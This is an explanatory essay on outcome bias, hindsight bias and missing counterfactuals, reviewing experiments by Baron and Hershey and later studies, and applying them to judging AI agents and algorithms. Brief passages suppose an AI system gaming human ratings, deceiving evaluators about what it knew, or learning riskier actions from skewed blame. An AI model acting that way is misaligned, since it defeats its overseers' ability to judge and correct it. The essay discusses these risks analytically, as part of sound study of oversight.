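# Judging AI decisions by their results: outcome bias and missing counterfactuals

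## Good decisions, good results and the difference between them

A decision made under uncertainty may lead to a bad result even if it was sound, or a good result even if it was careless. People who know the result tend to judge the decision by it, even when it gives no new information about the decision's quality. Psychologists call this outcome bias. A separate problem is that the result doesn't show what the other options would have produced. Both problems matter for AI because developers score and train systems partly by what happens after the systems act.

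Suppose a company uses an AI agent to buy its parts. Two suppliers charge the same price for the same part. Supplier A delivers on time with probability 0.7 and supplier B with probability 0.5, and the agent has no other information that distinguishes them. The agent orders from A, and the delivery is late.

The agent chose correctly. When it placed the order, A offered a better chance of on-time delivery for the same money, and the agent had no reason to prefer B. A delivers late three times in ten, so even a buyer who always makes the better choice will see many late deliveries. But a manager who sees only the late delivery can't tell that the agent chose well, because she would have seen the same thing if it had picked the worse supplier and been unlucky, or had picked one at random without opening the delivery records. She also can't tell whether B would have done any better.

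AI agents already do this kind of work. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, where AI agents decide what to stock, how much to charge and which suppliers to use. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a simulated version, a benchmark in which an agent runs a vending business for a simulated year and has to deal with adversarial suppliers and late or failed deliveries. The agent's score is the money it holds at the end, averaged over five runs. The final balance depends on both the agent's choices over the year and its luck.

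### The basic terms

The expected value of an option is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. If an on-time delivery is worth $1,000 to the company and a late one is worth nothing, the expected value is 0.7 × $1,000 = $700 for ordering from A and $500 for ordering from B. A has the higher expected value whatever the exact sums, as long as the company prefers on-time parts to late ones and a late delivery from A is no worse than a late one from B. Expected utility theory generalises this by replacing money with utility, a measure of how much the decision-maker values each result. Its basic rule, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is to choose the act with the highest expected utility.

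Probabilities alone do not always determine the better choice. If a late delivery from A shut down the factory at a cost of $2,000, while one from B only wasted the order, A's expected value would fall to $700 − $600 = $100, and B would be the better choice despite its worse record. The decision theorist Ward Edwards argued in 1984 that a decision is a bet, and that its merit depends on the stakes and the odds.

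Ex ante means before anyone knows the result, and ex post means after. The order from A was worth $700 ex ante and nothing ex post. Decision quality is an ex ante measure of how good a choice was, given the information, options and aims the decision-maker had at the time. The agent's order scores well on it and would have scored the same had the parts arrived on time. Some accounts require more than a sound calculation. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide that draws on the experience of transport executives, evaluates a decision by whether it fits the facts, serves the values of the person or organisation behind it, is practical, and leaves room to change course. An agent with perfect delivery records would fail the test of values if the company cared about the suppliers' labour conditions and the agent ignored them.

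A policy is the rule or disposition by which a system chooses across many situations. The agent's policy might be "at equal cost, order from the supplier with the better delivery record". Over 1,000 such orders, this policy would result in about 700 on-time deliveries, compared with about 500 for a policy of always ordering from B. According to the Decision Education Foundation's *Defining Decision Quality*, good decisions lead to better outcomes on average but guarantee nothing in a single case. In poker, according to the National Academies guide, the correct play may have only a 51% chance of winning, and players have a disparaging word, "resulting", for calling a play bad because it lost.

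In the example, the manager shows outcome bias if she marks the agent down because the parts were late, even though she has the same records as the agent and accepts that nothing else was relevant. Hindsight bias instead distorts her estimate of the odds. Once she knows about the delay, she believes it was more predictable than it was. She might now say that anyone could have seen A would be late, though the day before she would have given it a 30% chance. The classic account is *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper that proposed the name "creeping determinism" for the way reported outcomes come to seem inevitable. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the 1975 findings and two failures.

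Hindsight bias can make a rating unfair by distorting the manager's estimate of the odds. She thinks the delay was likely, so she thinks the agent should have avoided it. Outcome bias in the strict sense affects the rating directly, without changing her estimate of the odds. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey drew this distinction in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), the paper that gave the field its main experiments. To isolate the direct effect, they told their subjects the probabilities. In ordinary life the two biases can work together and distort a rating more than either would alone.

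A counterfactual is what would have happened if the decision-maker had chosen a different option. In this example, it is the delivery that B would have made.

### Whether the result can make a choice right

Some philosophers would dispute that the agent chose correctly. Consequentialists hold that whether an act is right depends on its consequences, but they disagree about which consequences count. PhilPapers' *Objective and Subjective Consequentialism* defines objective consequentialism as the view that what is permissible depends solely on the facts about the possible outcomes, whatever evidence the agent had. On this view, ordering from A was wrong if B would have delivered on time, however sensible the order looked. Under subjective consequentialism, permissibility depends on the agent's evidence, so ordering from A was right.

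The economist Quiggin (2003), in *Word for Wednesday*, objects to the view that an act's actual consequences decide whether it was right. He argues that this view gives no guidance, since nobody choosing under uncertainty can tell which option will turn out best, and that it cannot settle whether an act was right even in retrospect. The supplier example shows one way this can happen. After the late delivery, nobody knows what B would have done, so nobody can say which order would have had the best result. The PhilPapers summary points out that if the world is not deterministic, there may be no fact about what an act's outcome would have been, only a spread of probabilities.

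A more practical argument for judging decisions ex ante is that praise and blame are meant to shape later choices. *Instrumental Judgment and Expectational Consequentialism*, an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, describes a doctor choosing between a procedure that always causes 10 minutes of pain and one that causes 20 minutes with probability 0.1 and none otherwise. He picks the second, which has an expected 2 minutes of pain, but the patient suffers the full 20. He should make the same choice if it came up again tomorrow, so people should call this one right. The essay acknowledges that this argument assumes his probabilities were roughly accurate. If they were not, the bad result may be a reason to revise them.

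Judging a decision ex ante still leaves open which information counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of consequentialism distinguishes consequences that a person foresaw from those the person could have foreseen. Its example is a father who feeds his children rotten meat because he did not notice the rot. The purchasing agent would be in the father's position if A had posted a public notice of a strike and the agent had never looked. The order was sound given the information the agent had, but failing to look was also a decision. A manager can assess that decision ex ante too, by asking what a check would have required and how likely it was to turn up something useful.

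### An error in the judge and a gap in the evidence

Outcome bias and the missing counterfactual both make results a poor guide to the quality of decisions, and they are easy to confuse. Outcome bias is a mistake people make. A manager who had the delivery records and was free of this bias would give the agent the same rating whether the parts came early or late.

That manager still would not know what B would have done. Either B would have delivered on time, and ordering from A lost the company a working week, or B would have been late as well, and the choice made no difference. If the two suppliers' delays are independent, each possibility has probability 0.5. If a storm closed the only road to the factory, B would almost certainly have been late too. The figures 0.7 and 0.5 do not show which of these situations she is in, and thinking more about the one late delivery will not help her.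 She needs evidence about B, or assumptions to use in its place.

How much the missing counterfactual matters depends on what she wants to find out. She can judge the quality of this one decision without it, because here she knows the odds the agent faced. She needs it to know what the agent's choice cost the company, or whether the agent does better than the human buyer it replaced. In other cases, she will often not know the odds and will have to estimate them from past deliveries. If the company only ever orders from A, it learns nothing new about B.

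Knowing the result of the rejected option would not remove the bias either. Baron and Hershey observe that this result is usually unknown in medical cases, but in one of their experiments with money gambles they could tell subjects what it was. Subjects then rated the same choice higher when the rejected gamble had turned out badly, so they were reacting to one more piece of irrelevant information.

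### Who knew what

A late delivery is sometimes a perfectly good reason to think less of the agent. To say when, Baron and Hershey sort information about possible outcomes and their probabilities by who has it:

- Actor information is what only the decision-maker knew when choosing. The agent might have received a message from A about staff shortages that nobody else at the company saw.
- Judge information is what only the judge knows when evaluating. The late delivery itself belongs here, since the agent could not have known about it when it ordered.
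- Joint information is what both had. If the agent and the manager worked from the same delivery records, the probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5 are joint information.

When a decision maker had information that the judge lacks, the result can be a clue to what that information was. After a delay, a manager who does not know what messages the agent received may reasonably think it a little more likely that the agent ignored a warning. Reducing Suffering describes a similar case in which two drivers run a red light and one hits a child. That driver is somewhat more likely to be the one who never looked at the street. Baron and Hershey accept that when the judge knows only the result, a bad result is reasonable first evidence of a bad decision, as with space-shuttle accidents. The strength of this evidence depends on how much luck affects the result.

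Results can also legitimately be used to learn the odds for next time. When cards are drawn with replacement, each draw is informative only if the deck's composition is unknown. Suppose the estimate of 0.7 for supplier A came from seven on-time deliveries in ten. One more late delivery lowers it to seven in eleven, or about 0.64. If the estimate came from 7,000 in 10,000, one late delivery barely changes it. The revised estimate is relevant to the next order, but it does not make the last order a worse decision, because the agent could not have used a delivery that had not yet happened.

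Using a result to judge a decision is therefore an error only when the judge already knows everything relevant that the decision-maker knew. In that case the result adds no information about the decision, and any weight the judge gives it is bias. Baron and Hershey designed their experiments to meet this condition, and subjects' ratings still depended on the results. They concede that some subjects may not have believed they knew everything the decision-maker knew, but argue that such subjects are still biased unless they have a good reason for the disbelief.

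The condition is hard to meet outside an experiment, and studies can miss it too. Hershey and Baron later criticised research on judgement by outcomes for failing to establish that the judgements were biased. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism relied on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of reasoning from "if P then Q" and "Q" to "P", and that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without first deciding whether it is a bias. Bad decisions often end badly, but concluding from this that a decision which ended badly was probably bad would be the same fallacy. The probability also depends on how often good decisions end badly.

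AI decisions are hard to judge because an AI system may have a great deal of actor information. An AI purchasing agent can read every message and record the company holds in the time a manager takes to open one. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people's ratings of a model's outputs shape its later behaviour, depends on accurate human judgement. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) warns that when a system's abilities exceed the rater's ability to evaluate it, the ratings may reward behaviour that only looks good.

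*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an ideal, "informed oversight", that is close to Baron and Hershey's condition. The overseers know everything the AI "knew" when it produced its outputs, and they correctly endorse those outputs. This will not happen by default when the AI is more capable than its overseers, because it will act for reasons that people do not understand. The paper therefore proposes methods that use the AI itself to make those reasons understandable.

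Until such methods work well, a manager may need results as evidence, even though relying on them will lead her to punish bad luck. Baron and Hershey thought results were especially useful when decision-makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew. If the purchasing agent reports that it saw no sign of trouble at supplier A, the manager has to decide how far to believe it, and the late delivery may be her only evidence that did not come from the agent.

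## How results distort people's judgement of decisions

Baron and Hershey ran five experiments in which students knew everything the decision-maker knew, and how things turned out. The students answered questions about the decision and the person who made it, and in all five experiments they gave more favourable answers after a good result.

### Surgery, gambles and card decks

In the first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania read 15 short medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man has stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead, and the operation succeeds. Elsewhere in the questionnaire, the students read the same case again, except that the operation fails and the man dies. They rated each decision from −3 (incorrect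 and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite decision inexcusable). Baron and Hershey reminded them to rate the thinking behind the decision.

Students rated the physician's decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, success raised the rating by 0.70 on average. The effect exceeded one point when a physician had picked one of two equally good diagnostic tests, and it disappeared when a physician had ordered a worthless test. In 46% of the pairs, students gave both versions the same rating, and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Showing both versions to the same people therefore probably made the effect look smaller than it was.

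Afterwards, Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the result should have counted. Seven said no and one was unsure. As a group, the seven had still rated decisions higher when the results were good. Four of the eight said they had ignored the results, but each had rated the successful decisions higher, by 0.29 to 1.43 points.

The second experiment used 41 students, a finer rating scale from −30 to 30, and a new case about X-rays for cancer. A good result raised ratings by 4.97 points when a physician chose surgery, 4.15 when the patient chose it, and 3.50 in the cancer cases.

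A student reading a medical story might suspect that the physician knew more than the story mentioned, or doubt that anyone could sum up an operation in one percentage. The third experiment avoided these problems by using gambles on a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man can take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. The gamble has the higher expected value, $240, but a cautious person could sensibly take the $200. The 40 students rated his decision to gamble 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Across four pairs of this kind, ratings averaged 9.91 points higher after a win than after a loss, about a sixth of the scale.

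In other versions, the man took the $200 and then learned what the gamble would have paid. Ratings of his choice averaged 15.1 when the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 when it would have paid $300. Across all such pairs, a bad result for the rejected option raised the rating by 5.03 points, about half the effect of the result he actually got, even though the rejected option didn't change what he took home.

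People sometimes call a decision bad when they only mean that it ended badly, and the students might have read the question that way. In the fourth experiment, Baron and Hershey therefore asked every student at the end whether the result should count, and kept ratings of decision quality only from the 29 who said no. The physician in these cases never performed the procedure, so the result couldn't reflect surgical skill. A good result still raised the rating of the decision by 2.90 points. Students also predicted the physician's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100, imagining that patients would use the predictions to choose a doctor, and a good result raised these predictions by 3.41 points. Both effects are small, but they come from people who said the result shouldn't count.

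The fifth experiment asked 111 members of a class on thinking and decision making mainly for a choice, with a single rating at the end. They imagined that another student would bet on their behalf, with $20 at stake each time. The student bet once on each of two decks of cards, and a red card won. Half the cards in one deck were red, and nobody knew the proportion in the other, the mystery deck. Each subject saw only one kind of result, either two wins or two losses. Subjects stated how much they would pay, or would need to receive, to let that student go on choosing.

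When the student began with the mystery deck, the losing student had made the better choice. Drawing a winning red card from that deck is a sign that it holds more red cards, so the student should stay with it after a win and switch after drawing a losing black card. The student always switched. Yet after the wins, 13 subjects became more willing to let the student decide and one became less willing. After the losses, 3 became more willing and 12 less. About half of the subjects in these two groups did not change their answer. In the final rating of the student as a decision-maker, most subjects in the experiment answered "average". Of the 13 who answered otherwise after losses, 11 rated the student below average.

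### Replications

Small groups of students can show that an effect exists but give a poor estimate of its size. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online and registered their main predictions and analyses before collecting data. Each participant read one version, in which either the physician or the patient made the decision and the operation either succeeded or failed. Every version gave the operation's mortality rate as 8%.

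The physician's decision averaged 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure, and the patient's averaged 1.76 and 0.90. These effects are 1.10 and 0.77 in Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings. Aiyer and colleagues calculated effects of 0.53 and 0.21 for the same two cases in the original experiment. They advise caution in comparing those figures with their own, because their participants had no earlier answer to remember and repeat.

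Some features of the replication may have enlarged the effect. Before rating the decision, participants had to answer questions about the story correctly, including whether the operation had succeeded. Aiyer and colleagues acknowledge that this may have drawn participants' attention to the result or led them to think it should matter. Some participants also objected that the physician, not the patient, had made the decision, and this objection was more common when the operation failed. In the versions where the patient decided, almost nobody mentioned ethics, so that objection can't explain the effect there.

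The replication also complicates the claim that people judge decisions by results even when they think they shouldn't. Asked whether they should take the result into account, participants in every version averaged above 4 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). Only 44 people leaned towards no. They still showed the bias, with average ratings of 1.71 after success and 0.96 after failure (d = 0.64), but the group is so small that the effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08. The paper's discussion mistakenly describes these 44 as the people who thought results important. Most of this larger and more varied sample accepted the use of results, which most of Baron and Hershey's students had rejected. The evidence that people show the bias even when they reject the use of results therefore comes from three small groups: 7 students in the first experiment, 29 in the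 fourth, and these 44.

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a still larger data set, surveyed 2,058 Americans on more than 500 questions. It includes the bypass story with an important change in the stated mortality, which was 8% when the operation succeeded and 2% when it failed. The table shows the average rating of the physician's decision in each study, on a scale from −3 to 3.

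| Study | Stated mortality (success / failure) | Rating after success | Rating after failure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey | 8% / 8% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | 8% / 8% | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 |
| Toubia and colleagues, first survey | 8% / 2% | 1.66 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Toubia and colleagues, retest | 8% / 2% | 1.64 | 1.04 | 0.60 |

The two groups in this survey judged different decisions, because the mortality figures differed. The operation that failed was the better choice, since it offered the same benefit at a quarter of the risk. Anyone who judged by the odds alone would have rated it at least as high as the one that succeeded, yet participants rated it much lower. The difference of 0.78 is therefore good evidence that results affect people's judgement, but it is smaller than the true effect if participants paid any attention to the mortality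 figures.

In the retest about four weeks later, the same people read the same versions. The difference between the groups persisted, but this doesn't show that it would appear in a new sample.

Toubia and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, answer the questions as each participant would, based on that person's other survey answers. The simulated participants all approved of the physician's decision, and their ratings did not differ significantly between success and failure. This doesn't show that the model based its ratings on the odds, because it was also far more willing than people to accept a risky vaccine. Toubia and colleagues suggest that its answers may reflect more trust in the medical profession than people have.

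### Why results change the rating

Results may distort people's judgement of decisions through hindsight bias. If a judge comes to think that the man was always likely to die, the decision to operate looks reckless. In Fischhoff's 1975 experiments, people read short accounts of events with several possible endings, and some were told which ending had supposedly occurred. They judged that ending more likely than people who weren't told an ending did, even when the report was false. The report also changed which facts in the account they considered relevant. Most were unaware of its influence, so they overestimated what they would have known without it and what other people had known.

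Later evidence suggests that hindsight bias is usually modest and depends on how researchers measure it. A meta-analysis by Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) found a small overall effect, with a correlation of 0.17. They estimated that the bias would change the decisions of at most 7–27% of people, depending on the task, and might change none. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who knew how an event had ended gave that ending an average probability of 58.85%. When the experimenters then asked them to judge as if they did not know the ending, the average fell to 49.22%.

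*Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* found that participants remembered their earlier expectations as closer to the actual result than they had been. But they also showed the reverse of hindsight bias, rating the result as less foreseeable and less inevitable than they had before it happened. FORRT lists mixed replications of Fischhoff's work. Chen and colleagues (2021) reproduced his second experiment with 890 participants, while Seda and colleagues (2025) concluded that his work replicates poorly.

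Hindsight bias can't be the main explanation for Baron and Hershey's results, because their subjects knew the odds. It matters more when people have to estimate the odds themselves. LaBine and LaBine (1996) described a therapist who did not warn a person whom a patient had talked of harming. When the patient went on to seriously injure that person, participants were more likely to call the therapist negligent and rated the attack as more foreseeable.

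Results may also change which arguments come to mind. People think more about the risk of surgery after a patient dies on the operating table, and more about the benefit after a patient recovers. Both arguments were equally good before the operation. Someone judging the decision may try to ignore the result and still find one argument more convincing, even if her estimate of the probabilities hasn't changed.

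Baron and Hershey tested this idea in their second experiment. After rating each decision, students rated the importance of several arguments for and against it, such as the chance that the operation would succeed and give the man a better life than ten more years with pain. If the result works by making arguments salient, students who read about a success should give more weight to the arguments in favour. They did so when a physician had chosen surgery, but not to any significant degree when the patient had chosen it or in the cancer-testing cases, although the result had changed the ratings of the decision in those cases too. Their ratings of the desirability of each possible result followed the same pattern. Baron and Hershey could not explain the discrepancy, and concluded that salience explains only part of the bias.

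Even in the positive finding, some students may have been justifying a verdict they had already reached, because they rated the arguments after rating the decision. The roulette gambles also gave mixed results. Students gave more weight to the favourable arguments when the man won his gamble, but the result of a gamble he rejected had no significant effect on how they weighed the arguments, even though it changed how they rated his choice.

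Baron and Hershey's other main explanation is that people take a bad result as a sign of a bad decision, which is a useful rule, even where it doesn't fit. People may learn the rule by seeing others punished for sensible choices that went wrong. After enough practice, they might apply it without checking whether they could learn anything new from the result. Some students in the fourth experiment openly defended the rule, saying that a result indicates how well someone made the decision. This explanation is hard to test because it fits all the experiments, including the roulette gambles. Baron and Hershey did not vary how useful the rule was or how often their subjects had relied on it.

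A few students seemed to think that luck was a trait that would help a doctor's next patient. One wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions". This belief is false, but it would give someone a reason to prefer a lucky doctor. Baron and Hershey compare it to a belief in clairvoyance. They suggest that it might also explain an earlier experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer, in which people were less willing to sell a lottery ticket if they had chosen its number themselves.

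Aiyer and colleagues tested three further explanations for why results affect ratings: people think results are important, they hold the decision-maker more responsible, or they think most others would have made the same choice. Only the third received any support. Participants who read about a success were somewhat more likely to think that most people would have gone ahead with the operation, and this belief accounted for about 15% of the bias. The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers warn against relying on it.

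### Coaches and lucky escapes

All of this evidence comes from people judging invented cases, with little to lose from a mistake. Baron and Hershey also left open whether people judge their own decisions the same way. Professional basketball gives some evidence on both points. Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, studied how coaches change their strategy, including the starting line-up, between games. Coaches were more likely to make changes after a loss than after a win, even, as Aiyer and colleagues note, when the loss was narrow and uninformative.

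Close games matter most because a team that loses by one point has usually played about as well as a team that wins by one, and a single late shot can decide the result. A coach would learn almost the same thing about whether his line-up worked from either result. He should therefore make slightly more changes as the margin worsens, with no sudden jump between a one-point win and a one-point loss.

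But a jump does not prove that coaches misjudge their own decisions. After a loss, a coach might replace a starter he still believes in because he expects owners, reporters and fans to judge him by the score and to think him complacent if he changes nothing. In that case the bias is theirs, but it still affects who plays.

Chance plays a similar part in near misses, in which a risky choice avoids harm only by luck. In one experiment from Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley's *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), participants judged the manager of an unmanned space mission who had cut corners under time pressure and left a possible design flaw uninvestigated. In one version, the mission went smoothly. In another, the flaw caused a problem after launch, but the craft survived because of the way it happened to be facing the sun. In a third, the flaw caused the same problem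 and the craft was lost because its alignment was unlucky. Participants judged the manager about as favourably after the lucky escape as after the smooth mission, and more harshly after the loss.

Participants judged the manager similarly after the near miss and the success, but more harshly after the loss. Yet they learned that the flaw was real from both the near miss and the loss, which differed only in the position of the sun. It would be reasonable to think less of him after learning about the flaw, but if participants had been using the result as evidence about his choices, they would have judged him equally harshly in both cases.

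This can make the next decision worse. In another of Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through possible bad weather, and those who knew of earlier near misses were more willing to take the risk. An organisation that counts lucky escapes as successes will tend to keep the habits that caused them. It is also unlikely to investigate those habits until they cause a failure because, as Baron and Hershey remark, people don't usually set up a commission of inquiry into a policy that turned out well.

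Outcome bias can also affect professional evaluators. In an experiment by Emerson and colleagues (2010), described by Aiyer and colleagues, peer reviewers received one of two versions of a fabricated medical manuscript, identical except that one reported a positive finding and the other did not. Reviewers were more likely to recommend the positive version for publication. König-Kersting and colleagues (2021) found that the results of risky investments affected how much people trusted a financial agent, even when chance alone had determined those results. Some research on medical decisions suggests that the bias weakens with seniority.

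### Blame and moral luck

The students in these experiments may have meant that the physician whose patient died deserved more blame, and they may have been right. Most people accept that nobody deserves blame for what was outside their control, but they also blame a drunk driver who kills a pedestrian far more than an equally drunk driver who gets home safely, though the only difference is whether someone was in the road. The philosophers Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams introduced this problem as "moral luck" in a pair of papers in 1976.

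Nagel thought the conflict was real and that people could not resolve it simply by correcting the second judgement to fit the first. Luck also affects a person's character and the situations he faces, so anyone who consistently discounted it would find very little left to judge. Williams described a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel a kind of regret that no bystander could share, and Williams thought there would be something wrong with him if he didn't.

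Williams also imagines a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who abandons his family to work in Tahiti. Williams argues that only success could justify the choice, and that the painter can't know in advance whether he will succeed. If an injury on the voyage stopped him from painting, his decision would remain unproven, but if he reached Tahiti and turned out to have no great gift, it would have been unjustified. This second kind of failure shows something about the painter that was already true when he left. A losing spin of a roulette wheel shows no such thing about the person who placed the bet, so even Williams's argument gives little support to judging the gambler's decision more harshly because he lost.

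Baron and Hershey accept that results may affect punishment. They discuss an experiment by the psychologist Elaine Walster (1966), whose subjects held a driver more responsible for an accident when it did more damage. This needn't be an error if responsibility means how much punishment the driver deserves. Courts seldom know exactly what a driver knew, and serious damage is some evidence of serious negligence. Baron and Hershey suggest that even when courts do know, punishing in proportion to the harm may set a clearer precedent for other people. They compare this to the utilitarian case for punishing the innocent, which justifies a penalty by its effects on others rather than by what the person did. None of these reasons implies that the driver who caused more damage made a worse decision.

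Their original scale did not fully separate the two questions, because its lowest rating was "incorrect and inexcusable", and whether a decision was excusable is partly a question of blame. Toubia and colleagues changed that label to "incorrect, a very bad decision", and people still rated the decision lower when the operation failed. Responsibility doesn't seem to explain the results of the replication by Aiyer and colleagues either. Their participants held the decision-maker slightly more responsible after success than after failure, and these ratings did not account for the bias.

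Blame explains the results of the experiments with money even less well. The man who lost at roulette harmed only himself, and students also rated his decision lower when he refused a gamble that would have won, even though he went home with $200. In the card experiment, subjects were mainly asked who should place their next bets. Whatever the right view of moral luck is, it gave them no reason to prefer a student who had won with the mystery deck and then abandoned it.

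## How people judge AI systems after good and bad results

The decision-makers in those experiments were all people, and an AI system might be judged differently. People may accept that it works with probabilities and forgive an unlucky failure, or they may expect a machine to be right every time and object more when it isn't. They may also ignore the machine and judge whoever chose to use it. The findings depend a good deal on whether researchers asked about rewards, blame, trust or responsibility.

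### Rewards for relying on a machine

Ismagilova and Ploner (2025), in *Ain't blaming you*, tested outcome bias when an algorithm was available. A principal handed a risky financial decision to an agent, who could make it alone or use the algorithm. The principal then rewarded or penalised the agent, either before or after learning how the investment turned out. Results heavily influenced the principals' assessments, whether the agent or the algorithm had made the decision.

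In the supplier example, the agent would be a purchasing manager who let an AI system choose between A and B. Her bonus would depend on whether the parts came on time, although A was the right choice either way. The agents in the experiment relied on the algorithm to the same extent, and took the same amount of risk, whether the principal set the reward before or after learning the result. Agents rewarded after the result was known might have been expected to protect themselves by taking less risk or by letting the algorithm decide.

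These principals were paying a person, and nobody rewarded or fined the algorithm. The experiment therefore shows that outcome bias still affects how principals judge a person who uses an algorithm, but people might judge the algorithm itself differently.

An algorithm might still partly shield its user from blame. In 2017 Lufthansa's fares rose sharply after its rival Air Berlin went bankrupt, and the airline blamed its automated booking system. The president of Germany's cartel office answered that companies can't hide behind algorithms. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) tested whether people can avoid blame this way.

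At a German university, 149 people each solved ten logic puzzles. Each then chose whether their own answers or a substitute's would determine another participant's bonus. The substitute was another person for 76 of them and an algorithm for the other 73. The experimenters had programmed the algorithm to make as many errors as the people in the room. One of the ten answers, drawn at random, decided whether the other participant got the bonus. That participant could then raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to 40 units (€4). Participants set these amounts in advance for each combination of choice and result. The table shows the averages.

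| Whose answers counted | Reward after success | Reward after failure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own answers (human substitute available) | 20.28 | 7.29 | 12.99 |
| Human substitute's | 20.94 | 8.26 | 12.68 |
| Own answers (machine substitute available) | 23.78 | 8.53 | 15.25 |
| Machine substitute's | 27.00 | 12.96 | 14.04 |

Feier and colleagues focus on the failures. People who had relied on the machine got 12.96 units when it failed, while people who had failed by themselves got 8.53, a barely statistically significant difference (p = 0.041). People who had relied on another person had no such advantage. They conclude that people can shift blame for a bad result to a machine but not to another human.

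The evidence for that contrast is weak. One comparison was statistically significant and the other wasn't, but that doesn't show that machines protect people from blame better than human substitutes do. Compared directly, the average reward was 12.96 after a machine failed and 8.26 after a human substitute failed. Individual rewards varied so widely that this gap of 4.70 is only about 1.2 standard errors, which could easily occur by chance.

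The result had a much larger effect. Success earned 13 to 15 units more than failure in every row, about three times the advantage of having a machine to blame. Participants in the machine group had all seen a chart of the machine's errors, so one wrong answer gave them almost no new information about whether relying on it was sensible. Yet they still halved the reward after a failure. But they had also won or lost the bonus themselves, so some of the difference may have come from gratitude or disappointment rather than from their view of whether the decision was sound.

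The decision-makers didn't take much advantage of the machine either. The share who used it was 56.2%, compared with 46.1% who used a human substitute, and this difference was not significant. They based their choice mainly on how well they thought they had done on the puzzles.

### A robot that got lucky

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, asked people to judge a machine directly. Their 513 participants read about Jarvis, who manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that makes its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. The story ended either with a dry season that left the fertiliser undiluted and caused many people nearby serious health problems, or with heavy rain that diluted it so that nobody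 suffered. Each participant read one of the 12 combinations, then rated how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved, both from 1 to 7.

Much as in Baron and Hershey's experiments, readers know what the decision-maker knew, and only luck separates the two endings.

Jarvis's knowledge had by far the largest effect on ratings. Its partial eta squared, which measures how much of the variation in ratings a factor explains once the other factors are set aside, was 0.189 for wrongness and 0.219 for blame. The ending had a small effect on wrongness (0.018) and no significant effect on blame (0.002).

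But the average for blame combines opposite reactions. When Jarvis was a person or a company and hadn't known about the pollution, participants blamed Jarvis more when harm occurred, as people usually do. When Jarvis was a robot, they blamed it less when harm occurred than when the rain prevented it. Stuart and Kneer call this the "inverse outcome effect".

The evidence for this finding is fragile. The drop in blame was barely significant when the robot had known about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it hadn't (p = 0.078), and only about 43 people read each version. The evidence is stronger for the more modest claim that harm affects blame differently for a robot than for a person or a company (p < 0.001). After harm, participants blamed the robot less than the person or the company, whether or not the robot had known about the pollution.

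Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that people want somebody to answer for the harm. When many people fall ill, blaming the robot might let a responsible human avoid blame, so participants hold back. When nobody is hurt, they don't have this concern and blame the robot more freely. Alternatively, people may use blame to teach. If luck prevents harm, they want the robot to behave better, but if people are harmed, they look for the human whose behaviour needs to change. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because participants weren't asked whether anyone else was at fault.

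The answers about knowledge are also odd. The story said that the robot knew about the pollution, but after harm, participants were less inclined to agree that it knew than participants who judged a human in the same position (p = 0.027). Whether it later rained could not have changed what the robot knew in the spring. If this finding is real, the outcome led people to revise their view of what the robot knew, in the robot's favour.

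Stuart and Kneer warn that AI systems that learn from human blame might come to prefer riskier actions, since harmful actions would draw less blame. Whether this happens would depend on the system's other options. A robot that drew some blame for polluting with one fertiliser in both wet and dry years would still learn to avoid it if another fertiliser drew none. The danger is greater when the system must choose between two objectionable actions, one of which is more likely to do damage.

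### Less blame and less trust

People can stop trusting a machine even though they blame it less than they would a person. In *To err is human, not algorithmic*, Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova (2021) told participants about a man who had been wrongly turned down for a job or a mortgage, either by a person or by an algorithm. The 709 people in the main analysis found the algorithm's error less acceptable than the same error by a person, had more negative feelings about it and were less ready to forgive the algorithm. Yet they blamed the algorithm less and held it less accountable. They were also more inclined to act, for example by improving the algorithm or no longer using it.

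Blame and forgiveness make more sense when applied to a person than to a tool. A driver whose satnav directs her into a river doesn't usually forgive it and may not blame it, but she will probably buy a different one.

The difference between people's ratings of the algorithm and the human was similar whether the rejection hurt John a little or a lot, though severity may still have affected both ratings. Since John suffered an error in every version, the experiment can't show how people would have judged the same algorithm after a good result.

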